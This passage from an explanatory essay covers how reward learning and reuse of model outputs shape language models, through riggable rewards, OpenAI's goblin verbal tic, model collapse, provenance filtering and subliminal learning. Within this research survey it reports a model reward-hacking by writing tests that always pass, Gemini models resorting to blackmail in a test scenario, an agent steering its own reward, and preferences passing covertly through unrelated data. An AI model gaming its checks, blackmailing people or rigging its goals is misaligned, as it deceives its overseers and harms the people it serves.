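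Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses the goal. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the average of the reward functions the agent might learn depends on how it acts. If both parents always agree and the child doesn't know what they think, asking either one only reveals a fact that was already settled. This process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that the probabilities satisfy

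P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) × P(world | history).

The sum covers all the worlds the agent might be in. The agent's actions can change what it knows about the world, but the world alone determines the reward function.

In an intermediate case, each parent independently says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability. The child can't change the average result, so the process is not riggable, but the choice of parent still affects which goal the child gets.

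The researchers simulated this on a small grid, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and the father is closer than the mother. They counted the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary agent with one whose goal was fixed as whatever the mother would say if asked.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent | Its true reward | Agent with fixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", both known | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
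| Both "doctor", known | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Identical but unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because its goal becomes official only when she answers. In the second, it avoids asking because its goal stays half "banker" until someone answers.

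The length example is riggable in this sense, even though nobody is trying to manipulate anything. If the policy's correct answers had been its shorter ones, comparisons by the same people would have produced a reward model with b = −0.88, which favours shorter answers. The sign of b therefore depended on the policy's writing habits rather than people's tastes. A typical chatbot has less reason than the child to exploit this, because its developers freeze the reward model while the policy trains on it, so the policy gets no reward in that round for influencing the next set of comparisons.

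A reward is fully independent of the agent's actions only if a rule fixed in advance links it to facts the agent can't change. Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual rule that uses the reward the learning process would have produced if some default policy had been acting. For a chatbot, this could mean keeping the reward model trained on the first policy's answers. Later policies couldn't influence that model, but it could still be wrong, and in the length example it would reward length forever. Independence also almost certainly rules out letting people modify the learning process while it runs, which developers usually want to do, because the paper finds that such a process is almost certainly riggable.

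### Fresh comparisons where the new policy acts

Many developers would argue that people should compare the policy's own answers. A reward model is useful only if it scores the current policy's answers correctly, and old comparisons may provide no information about those answers.

The length example supports them. Suppose the second policy writes wrong answers of 600 words along with correct ones of 300. People again pick the correct answer 90% of the time, which gives a − 3b = 2.2. The first round gave a + 2b = 2.2, so the only solution is b = 0 and a = 2.2, the true values. But if the second policy writes only wrong answers of 600 words, every new pair is a tie, and the reward model learns nothing about length. Comparing the new answers with old ones would solve this.

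The best evidence for fresh comparisons comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of comparisons, reward training and policy training on small language models. A larger reward model stood in for human raters, so they could measure the policy's true score. After one round, policies that moved far from their starting point had negative true scores. After four rounds, policies that had moved equally far kept positive scores, and the gap between the learned and true rewards had narrowed. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some error remained after the fourth.

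Training produced the best policies when it restarted from the same initial model in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy didn't recover from early mistakes and became less varied. In Chen and colleagues' terms, restarting corresponds to α = 0 and continuing to α = 1, so the results fit their prediction about moving references.

Tien and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a preliminary test. They took ten runs from the latest robot policy, compared them with each other and with the old runs, and retrained the reward network on all the comparisons. After fifty repetitions, the robot still performed badly, even though the reward network still predicted comparisons well. This may be partly because they kept adjusting the same policy instead of restarting it.

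*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that a lightly trained model learned more from comparisons of a much stronger model's answers than from comparisons of its own. Models that had already been through thorough instruction training did better with their own answers.

If new comparisons are too expensive, developers can reweight the old ones by how likely the current policy is to write each answer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrained the reward model this way as the policy changed, and improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method needs the first policy's probability for every compared answer. Like other reweighting, it can't help with types of answer that the first policy never wrote.

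New comparisons are therefore necessary when the policy starts producing answers unlike those already compared, but if all of them come from the policy alone, its habits limit what can be learned from them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest generating pairs that differ in a single feature. In the length example, people could compare a correct 100-word answer with a correct 300-word answer. They would split evenly, which shows directly that b = 0. This is an intervention on length, because the developer sets the length instead of letting it depend on the policy's recall. The method works only for features that somebody has thought to vary and that the model can change without changing anything else.

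## OpenAI's goblins: a verbal habit carried from one model to the next

The chatbot that learned to write longer answers was an invented example, but OpenAI has described a real case in which a reward gave its models an unwanted habit. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for one playful style of answer. The habit then appeared in answers outside that style, and in a later model that never offered the style to users.

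*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that the context hardly calls for. A single use of "little goblin" doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't recur, which is partly why OpenAI took months to find the cause of the habit.

### The Nerdy personality

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this alarming. GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and the company then looked at which users were getting answers that mentioned goblins.

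ChatGPT let its users choose a personality, which added a set of instructions to the *system prompt*, the text a model receives before the user's message. The Nerdy personality told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The rate per response was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

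times as high as in the other responses.

A playful prompt could explain part of this without any fault in training. To check, OpenAI compared answers that the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, but this percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favoured these words. Perhaps creatures were common in playful answers, as length was common in correct ones in the earlier example.

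OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 once users could no longer select the personality. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were verbal tics, but that most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

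OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The public learned of this when OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the instruction appeared there twice.

### Transfer to other prompts

OpenAI's explanation has two parts. The first is that reinforcement learning carried the habit from the Nerdy prompt to other prompts. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. If the rate with the prompt rose from 1% to 10%, for example, a rate of 0.01% without it would rise to about 0.1%. This is good evidence of transfer, because OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt was present.

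The figures from the live product are less tidy. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 that OpenAI published in a chart:

| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

Nerdy answers contained about 40 times as many goblins as before, and default answers only 1.6 times as many. OpenAI doesn't explain why this differs from the nearly equal growth it saw in training. The two models may differ in many other ways, and users who choose different personalities probably ask different questions. Still, the order of the list suggests that the habit spread most easily to styles resembling the one OpenAI had rewarded.

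Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in small open models. They fine-tuned each model on answers that all mentioned a goblin, using a single system prompt, and then tested it with that prompt and others. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% of its answers under others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, with a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under others.

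They propose that a model has a default character which also influences the roles it plays. Training with a prompt close to the default changes this shared character, while training with an unusual prompt mostly changes one role. By this account, training with a Nerdy prompt should have kept the goblin habit mostly within the Nerdy role.

Earlier training can make a habit learned with one kind of prompt spread to others. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model only with role-playing prompts, it mentioned goblins in 0.4% of its answers to other prompts. When they first trained it to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then trained it with the role-playing prompts, the rate was 68.0%. The first stage alone produced 46.4%, so the second stage now raised the rate on other prompts too. Something similar could have happened at OpenAI if creature words had entered a model's default style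 before its personality training.

These goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI applied its reward through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on a different habit. A model trained under a prompt for an expert programmer learned to cheat by supplying its own test function, which always passed. It did this in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a habit as common under other prompts as under the training prompt.

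They also found they could prevent it by penalising the model during training if its answers without a system prompt changed. Cheating fell to 0.2% or less under all four prompts they tested, and the model's coding still improved. In the goblin experiment with the helpful-assistant prompt, the same idea cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. A developer can use this method without knowing about a habit in advance.

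### Reuse of the model's own answers

The second part of OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. Rewarding answers that contain creature words makes those words more common in the model's rollouts. OpenAI then uses some of the rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to produce the words.

The evidence for this part is weaker. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained examples with these words, so the model trained on them. OpenAI implies, but does not state, that earlier models wrote those examples, and its account includes no experiment that isolates their effect. Since GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI discovered the problem, the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. GPT-5.5 may also have inherited the habit through its weights, the numbers a network learns in training, if OpenAI built it on an earlier model.

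OpenAI could separate the first two causes by training four copies of a model from the same starting point, one for each combination of including or omitting the reward and the creature-word examples. The fixes can't separate them because they removed both at once. *SIGMA* (2026) uses a design that would help isolate the third cause. It has two series of language models in which each generation trains on text from the previous one. In one series, each generation starts again from the same base model, while in the other it inherits the previous generation's weights.

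Outside evidence confirms the rise but gives little indication of its cause. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, saw creature words increase across GPT models that it ran without any instruction to avoid them. Some people guessed that human raters had liked goblins, and others that the model had absorbed programmers' slang. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, from April 2026, describes an hour of small tests. Asked for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, while GPT-5.5 never did. The post took such results as evidence that the habit did not come from preference training, shortly before OpenAI traced it to a reward. Ten answers are too few to show this. A habit that appears in 1% of answers will not appear in a sample of ten 90% of the time, and a question about a favourite word may not bring out a habit of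 using metaphors.

### The arithmetic of the loop

A simple model shows when reuse can keep a habit going. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that contain a certain phrase, *q* the share among human writers, and *h* the share of human text in the next training set. If the next model reproduces the rate in its training data, then

p(next) = h·q + (1 − h)·p.

Suppose people use the phrase half the time and the current model uses it 80% of the time. If people wrote a quarter of the next model's training data and the current model wrote the rest, the next model's rate is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 72.5%. Repeating the process gives 66.9% for the model after that. Each round closes a quarter of the gap between the model and people, so reuse by itself makes a habit fade more slowly but doesn't make it grow.

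As with the photographs of doctors and nurses, the result changes if the developer collects answers in a way that favours the model's most likely choices. One way to do this is to lower the *temperature*, which controls how often the model departs from its most likely choice. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds in a two-way choice, so 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1 and a rate of 0.8 becomes 0.94. The next model has a rate of 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.94 = 0.83.

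| Round | Answers reused unchanged | Answers sharpened before reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.669 | 0.845 |
| Long run | 0.500 | 0.854 |

Human text keeps the phrase from taking over completely, but a one-quarter share isn't enough to bring the phrase back to the human rate. With this amount of sharpening, the share would have to be at least one half.

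Taori and Hashimoto prove a more general limit for a data set that keeps growing. In each round, people add *m* examples and the newest model adds *k*. Let δ be the most by which a model's rate can differ from the rate in its own training data, and assume that δ doesn't increase as the data set grows. The model's rate then never differs from the human rate by more than

((m + k) / m) × δ.

If a quarter of the new examples are human, the limit is four times δ, so a model that overuses a phrase by one percentage point relative to its training data can end up at most four points above the human rate. If only one example in a hundred is human, the limit rises to a hundred points, which every possible rate satisfies.

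Their experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, comes closest to isolating the reuse of rollouts. They fine-tuned it on human text, had it complete sentences, added the completions to the data and repeated this for 13 rounds, with the model writing 80% of the new text. Every round started from the original GPT-2, so a habit could pass from one round to the next only through the text.

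The researchers tracked quotation marks, which were common in the model's repetitive passages. With sampling, the average number per completion rose only from 0.4 to 0.6, but with beam search, which looks for the most probable text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above their estimated limit. A verbal habit can therefore pass from one model to the next through training text and become more frequent. Whether this happened at OpenAI depends on how the company chose the rollouts and how much human text it mixed in, and it has published neither.

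The same loop can also make a trait rarer. About 23% of the original human text was toxic, but only 14.5% of the first model's completions were. With beam search, this share fell to 11.5% after 13 rounds.

### Model collapse and human data

The best-known danger of training on generated text is the loss of rare material. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every thousand texts, and the next model trains only on a thousand texts from the current one. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, leaving the next model no example to learn it from. The formula for the loop doesn't show this because, with *h* = 0, it gives only the average rate, which stays the same. In a finite sample, chance moves the rate up or down each time, and without human text nothing pulls it back.

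Researchers call the resulting decline over repeated rounds *model collapse*. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if each generation trains only on synthetic data, and it typically appears within a few generations when too little fresh human data is added.

Developers rarely work this way. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) examined what the makers of Llama, GPT and Phi had disclosed about their training data. These developers had reused old data and added new material, so Vu and colleagues consider it most realistic to assume that each model trains on a sample of everything collected so far. Many studies find that keeping the original human data holds a model's error below a fixed limit, however many generations follow.

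Researchers still dispute how much protection this gives. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that training stays stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data remains high. It also cites findings that collapse persists in mixed data, or that accumulating data only delays it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model that received 10% fresh data in each round kept drifting further from the real distribution.

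Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. Suppose each new model uses a phrase one percentage point more often than its training data does, and a quarter of that data comes from humans and the rest from the previous model. The rate settles four points above the human rate. The error stops growing, so this is not collapse if collapse means endless decline, but the model remains worse than one trained on human text alone.

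Neither picture of collapse fits the goblins well. OpenAI says that no evaluation score dropped and no training measure spiked to reveal the problem. Human data may keep a model's overall error low while one small habit persists, and a test of overall quality won't detect that habit.

A habit might also spread from one company's models to another's. Vu and colleagues studied models that train on each other's published outputs, as models trained on web text probably do. In their theory and experiments, the models gained knowledge missing from their own data but became more alike on the tasks they shared.

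### What selection does

Collapse tends to remove rare words, yet "goblin" was rare and became common. Selection can explain the difference. Suppose a model writes two answers to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the higher reward for the next round of training. When exactly one answer mentions a goblin, the reward favours it with probability *r*. While goblins are rare, almost every goblin answer competes against one without a goblin, so their share among the kept answers is about 2r times their original share. Mixing in human text multiplies this by (1 − h). Even if people never mention goblins, the habit grows when

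2r(1 − h) > 1.

If a quarter of the data comes from humans, *r* must be above two thirds for the habit to grow. With a neutral reward (*r* = 0.5), the habit fades. At *r* = 0.9, it grows by about a third per round until goblins are no longer rare. OpenAI's figure of 76.2% can't be used as *r* here, because it counts datasets in which goblin answers scored higher, while *r* is the chance that a single goblin answer wins.

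The same process can be useful. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Ferbach and colleagues that models retrained on selected outputs move towards whatever earns the highest reward. Gwern's essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* argues that selection can make old model outputs valuable because it adds information the model didn't have. A person who picks the best of 1,024 answers adds at most ten bits. The essay also points out that real developers never discard all their human data, although the starkest model-collapse results assume they do.

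But selection adds information about whatever it measures. Keeping the programs that pass their tests teaches the next model about correct code, whereas the Nerdy reward passed on a bias towards creature words. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 result that biased selection can even speed up collapse.

Removing the reward was at least as important as filtering the data, because answers selected by the same reward could have reintroduced the creature words. Filtering also required knowing which words to look for, and OpenAI learned of the raccoons and pigeons only after it had started searching for goblins.

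## The proposal to filter training data by who wrote it

Unlike OpenAI with its creature words, a developer that knows which passages an earlier model wrote can treat them differently from human text without knowing what is wrong with them, or whether anything is. It can do this in three ways:

- *Drop* the policy's passages, so that the next model never sees them.
- *Mask* them, which keeps them as context but doesn't train the next model to reproduce them.
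- *Label* them, which keeps them along with a marker that names the writer.

Ortega and colleagues open their report with an imagined conversation between a customer and a fast-food assistant. The assistant claims that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer objects that the menu has tacos, and the assistant agrees, but it goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. If a developer drops the assistant's lines from this log, the customer's objection has nothing to refer to. Masking those lines instead keeps the false claim as context, so the next model can learn how people respond to it without learning to make it. Without masking, the larger of Lauffer's student models for coding gained almost nothing from the expert's help.

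A label shows that the claim came from a model that hadn't seen the menu. This follows the advice of Ortega and colleagues to treat x and do(x) as separate symbols. The word "cheeseburgers" is evidence about the menu only if it comes from someone who has read it. With separate markers, a network can learn to treat the word differently when the model made it up.

The markers that separate user and assistant turns in chat data identify the role of each turn rather than its writer. In a fine-tuning set, the turns marked as the assistant's may come from a human contractor, a stronger model and an earlier version of the model being trained.

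### A log with two writers

The prize-or-frog game shows what each version does to a model's predictions. Suppose a log contains 100 episodes by the expert, who knows where the prize is, and 300 by a model that guesses. The expert finds 100 prizes and the model finds 150. A new model trains on this log to predict what is in a box that someone has just opened. If nothing in the log names the player, it learns the pooled rate:

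(100 + 150) / (100 + 300) = 62.5%.

This is wrong for both players, since the expert finds a prize 100% of the time and the guessing model finds one 50% of the time. The new model also has no information about where the prize is, so 50% is the right prediction for its next guess.

| Treatment of the 300 guesses | Predicted chance of a prize after the new model's own guess |
|---|---|
| Drop | 100% |
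| Mask the choice of box, no label | 62.5% |
| Label | 50% |

Masking doesn't help here because it covers only the old model's output, which is its choice of box. The contents of the box are still a training target, and the network can't distinguish the boxes that somebody opened blindly from the others. If the developer masks the contents too, the 300 guesses have no effect and the prediction goes back to 100%. More guesses would dilute the error, but it would take 4,900 guesses to bring the pooled rate down to 51%.

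The error matters if playing costs something. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and opening a box costs 60, so a guess loses 10 on average. A model that predicts a 50% chance of winning can calculate that it shouldn't play, but one that predicts 62.5% calculates an average gain of 2.5 and keeps playing at a loss.

The 150 frogs also rule out the possibility that both boxes hold prizes, which the expert's recordings alone could not. The guesses alone wouldn't be enough either, because they don't show whether the aim is to find the prize or the frog. Expert data shows what to do, but only the model's own data shows how a guess turns out, so a developer who drops everything the model wrote loses that evidence.

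Dropping the old model's episodes would lose nothing if the model had also invented the contents of the boxes, as the stock trader invented its profits.

Labels must also be used correctly when the new model plays. If the program requests the next move under the model's marker, the network will imitate the old guesses, along with any habits they show. If it requests the move under the expert's marker and leaves that marker in the record, the network will base later predictions on its own guess as if the expert had made it. The program should instead have the network predict the expert's move, sample a move from that prediction, and record it under the model's marker.

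In longer games, labels for who produced each episode are not enough. If the player gets a second try after finding a frog, the log doesn't show what the expert would do next, because no expert episode in it contains a frog. Someone has to ask the expert about the model's own episodes, as in counterfactual teaching.

### Filtering by content

Filters that select examples by content, like OpenAI's, don't need a record of who wrote each example. But in several experiments, the behaviour often remained after such filtering.

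In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee describe trying to remove seven behaviours from a small version of OLMo 3, an open language model. The behaviours included using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned the model on 25,000 examples and scored each example for how much it seemed to contribute to a behaviour, using either a language model that read the examples or measurements inside the network. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, trained again from the same starting point, and compared the result with removing the same number at random.

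Only refusal fell clearly further than it did when data was removed at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say such things less often. Most of the behaviours appeared even after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model had already learned an assistant's character and habits, and that almost any assistant-like data brings them out.

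The experiment's starting point makes this plausible. OLMo 3 had already trained on a lot of similar material before the fine-tuning, including a collection that supplied part of the fine-tuning set. Filtering worked somewhat better when the experiment started from an earlier version that lacked this material. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about late filtering than about filtering in general.

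Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers out of training examples and found that the model used bold as often as before. One reader of the post quickly repeated this test and reported that removing bold from the right examples did help. In that reader's test, the model used bold in 69% of its answers before any fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original, perhaps because the questions differed. Another reader suggested that the cues that bring out a character are spread through the whole data set in forms that people can't recognise. If so, no content filter would find them.

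Rosser and Lee also ran a control test in which they knew the source of the trouble. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then removed 6,000 examples, chosen in different ways:

| Basis for removal | Risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
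| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| Chance | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Measurement inside the network | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| A language model's judgement | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Label naming the source | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The source label worked perfectly, but a judge that read only the text did effectively as well, because risky financial advice is easy to recognise. A source label is more useful when the source is harder to tell from the text.

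Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) compares writer and content more directly. The researchers studied two faults of Gemini models, which sometimes doubted that the year was really 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, varying which model had written the responses. Both faults appeared when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also has them. Neither persisted when the researchers instead used OLMo's original responses, which two other companies' models had written.

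For 734 of the prompts, a response mentioned a date. The confusion about dates went away when the researchers used the other models' responses to these prompts and Gemini's to the rest, but it hardly changed when they dropped the 734 prompts. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

Both procedures remove the same Gemini responses, but only one replaces them with another writer's. After a removal, the student seems to learn the same behavior from the remaining Gemini text, while a replacement shows it a different way to behave. Replacing the suspect writer's text may therefore work where dropping it fails. But the writer doesn't explain everything. Gemini also expressed distress when users kept telling it that it was wrong, and how much it did so depended little on which model had written the responses.

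Content filters do better at removing knowledge. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it used a classifier to remove harmful information from pretraining data, then trained models from scratch. The models knew less about the harmful topics and were otherwise about as capable. A model has few ways to learn a fact it never reads, but it can pick up a manner of answering from almost any text by a writer who answers that way.

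### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model's preference can pass to another model through data that doesn't mention it at all. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers, and a filter discards every continuation that contains anything but numbers and separators.
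3. A student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining sequences.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than it did before.

As a simplified example, suppose training makes a teacher model favour cats in its answers by changing a weight that also slightly affects which numbers it generates. A student that starts with the same weights can learn to reproduce those numbers by changing the same weight, which makes it favour cats too. In an unrelated network, the weight that affects the numbers may not affect answers about cats.

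This is why most accounts, including *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), give a shared base model as a condition for the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights. It also points out that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, as does paraphrasing text data.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the condition on small open models and found that it isn't strictly necessary. They counted how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student of an unbiased teacher did:

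| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

Transfer between unrelated models is therefore possible but usually weak. Many of the largest gains between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's language. Tang and colleagues also disagree with earlier work about shuffling. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia models.

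These results weaken one argument in the Google DeepMind post. The researchers counted their findings as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro start from different weights. Different starting weights no longer rule out subliminal learning, although the typical transfer between different models looks too small to explain the whole effect.

Researchers also disagree about how often subliminal learning occurs in practice. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, a preference for cats transferred best with few added weights, a preference for eagles transferred best with more, and neither transferred when they trained the whole network. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained the whole of a very small network.

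Where the effect does occur, it can last. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, taught a model to prefer owls and then built three chains of ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on its predecessor's numbers. The first teachers always mentioned owls when asked to choose an animal. The first generation of students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the base model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues picked two of the chains because the filter let most of the teachers' output through, so an average teacher might pass on less of the preference.

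A filter that admits only digits and punctuation is as strict as a content filter can be, but a filter by writer would have caught every sequence, because a model wrote them all. Filtering by writer would miss another route that Tang and colleagues found in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though the researchers had screened the text for bears. A record of who wrote the text would name only the student, so to be useful here, provenance has to include the models that scored or selected the text.

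These experiments are also relevant to labels, because a student's new preference depends heavily on whether its training prompt is present. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, under a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. In one setting, the students named wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under a prompt that called the model Qwen. Putting a marker before the policy's old text might similarly confine the old habits to text that follows the marker.

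But a confined habit is still in the network. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, yet its internal activations were still shifted towards those of the owl-loving teachers. Adding the same shift to the base model made it mention owls, with or without the system prompt. A developer who labels the policy's old passages should therefore also mask them, so that the next model learns from what followed them without being trained to reproduce the habits they contain.

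### Finding out who wrote a text

Inside a company, the program that runs a model can record who wrote each passage when it appears, along with the model's version and the prompt. The propensities in a recommender's log are a fuller record, because they also show what else the policy might have done. It is harder to keep this information attached when someone copies, edits or accepts the text. Most programs save only the words, but an email program could store "Warm regards" as "suggested, then accepted".

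Without a log, one could ask the model which texts it wrote. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, showed a small chat model one text at a time and asked whether it was the author. They counted how often it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's, where guessing would give 50%. The model scored between 52.3% and 65.8% on four collections of texts, and the lowest score could easily be chance. The version without chat training stayed at chance on all four, which suggests that the chat model had learned its own style from that training.

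Distinguishing the model's own text from other models' text is harder. When the researchers presented two texts side by side, the model at first seemed able to do this, but it was relying partly on length, and most of the ability disappeared once they trimmed the texts to equal length. They also found a direction in the network's activations that controlled the model's answer about whether it had written a text. Pushing the activations one way made it identify any text as its own, and pushing them the other way made it answer that it had written none of them. Because the answer can be changed this way, it is a poor substitute for a record of who wrote the text.

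Calculating how probable the model finds each text would have been more reliable than asking it which texts it wrote. In all four collections, the model assigned higher probability to its own texts than to the human ones, but its answers reflected little of this difference. A developer who still has the old model can compute these probabilities. However, this method will mistake some predictable human prose for the model's, and it requires the right model for comparison.

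A *watermark* records in the text itself that a model wrote it. While the model writes, a program slightly raises the probability of words from a secret list, and anyone who has the list can count them later. Suppose the list covers half of normal word use, and the program raises this to 60%. A text of 1,000 words will then contain about 600 listed words instead of 500. Chance rarely moves this count by more than about 30, which makes the watermark easy to detect. A ten-word sentence will contain about six listed words instead of five, which is too small a difference to show whether the model wrote it, and a two-word closing can't carry a watermark at all.

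Vo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sander and colleagues in which a student model trained on watermarked text picked up a faint version of the watermark. Standard detectors missed it, but a purpose-built test found it. A developer can use such a test to learn that a model has trained on another model's output, but not which documents were responsible.

Text from the open web usually has no log and often no watermark. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI now writes up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 posts, 400 of them by AI, and filters them with a detector that classifies 66% of each kind correctly, about the same as the chat model's best result. The detector removes 264 AI posts and 204 human ones, so the AI share falls only from 40% to 26% and a third of the human text is lost. A detector that was right 95% of the time would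 reduce the AI share to 3%.

Developers should not necessarily remove all AI-written text from training data. In Vu and colleagues' experiments, models learned useful things from each other's text, so a web filter that drops everything written by AI would also remove some useful data. Developers have a greater need to distinguish their own earlier models' text from other models' text, because their own models' text is most likely to reinforce habits the next model already has. Ackerman and Panickssery's model could barely make this distinction.

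### What a perfect record would still miss

Filtering by author would miss some of the program's influence even if a log correctly named the writer of every word. A user who has seen "Warm regards" suggested for months may start to type it unprompted. The log would correctly credit the user, but the phrase is not exogenous, because the user wouldn't have typed it without the earlier suggestions. Similarly, someone who asks a model for a draft and then rewrites every sentence may keep the draft's structure and choice of facts. To measure this influence, the company could switch off suggestions for a random group of users and later compare what they type with what other users type. That would show how much the program had changed people's writing on average, but not which messages it had changed.

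The policy also affects the situations in which people write. The fast-food customer insists on tacos only because the assistant has just said something false. If a developer keeps the customers' lines and drops the assistant's, the log will contain far more objections than ordinary conversations do, even though humans wrote every line. These objections are useful if the next model is likely to make the same mistake, because they show how customers respond to it. Otherwise, they misrepresent how customers talk.

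Human text can also carry a model's bias if a model selected it. For example, a developer might use a language model to grade web pages written by people, then train only on those with high grades. The selection would reflect the grader's preferences, much as OpenAI's reward favoured answers that mentioned creatures.

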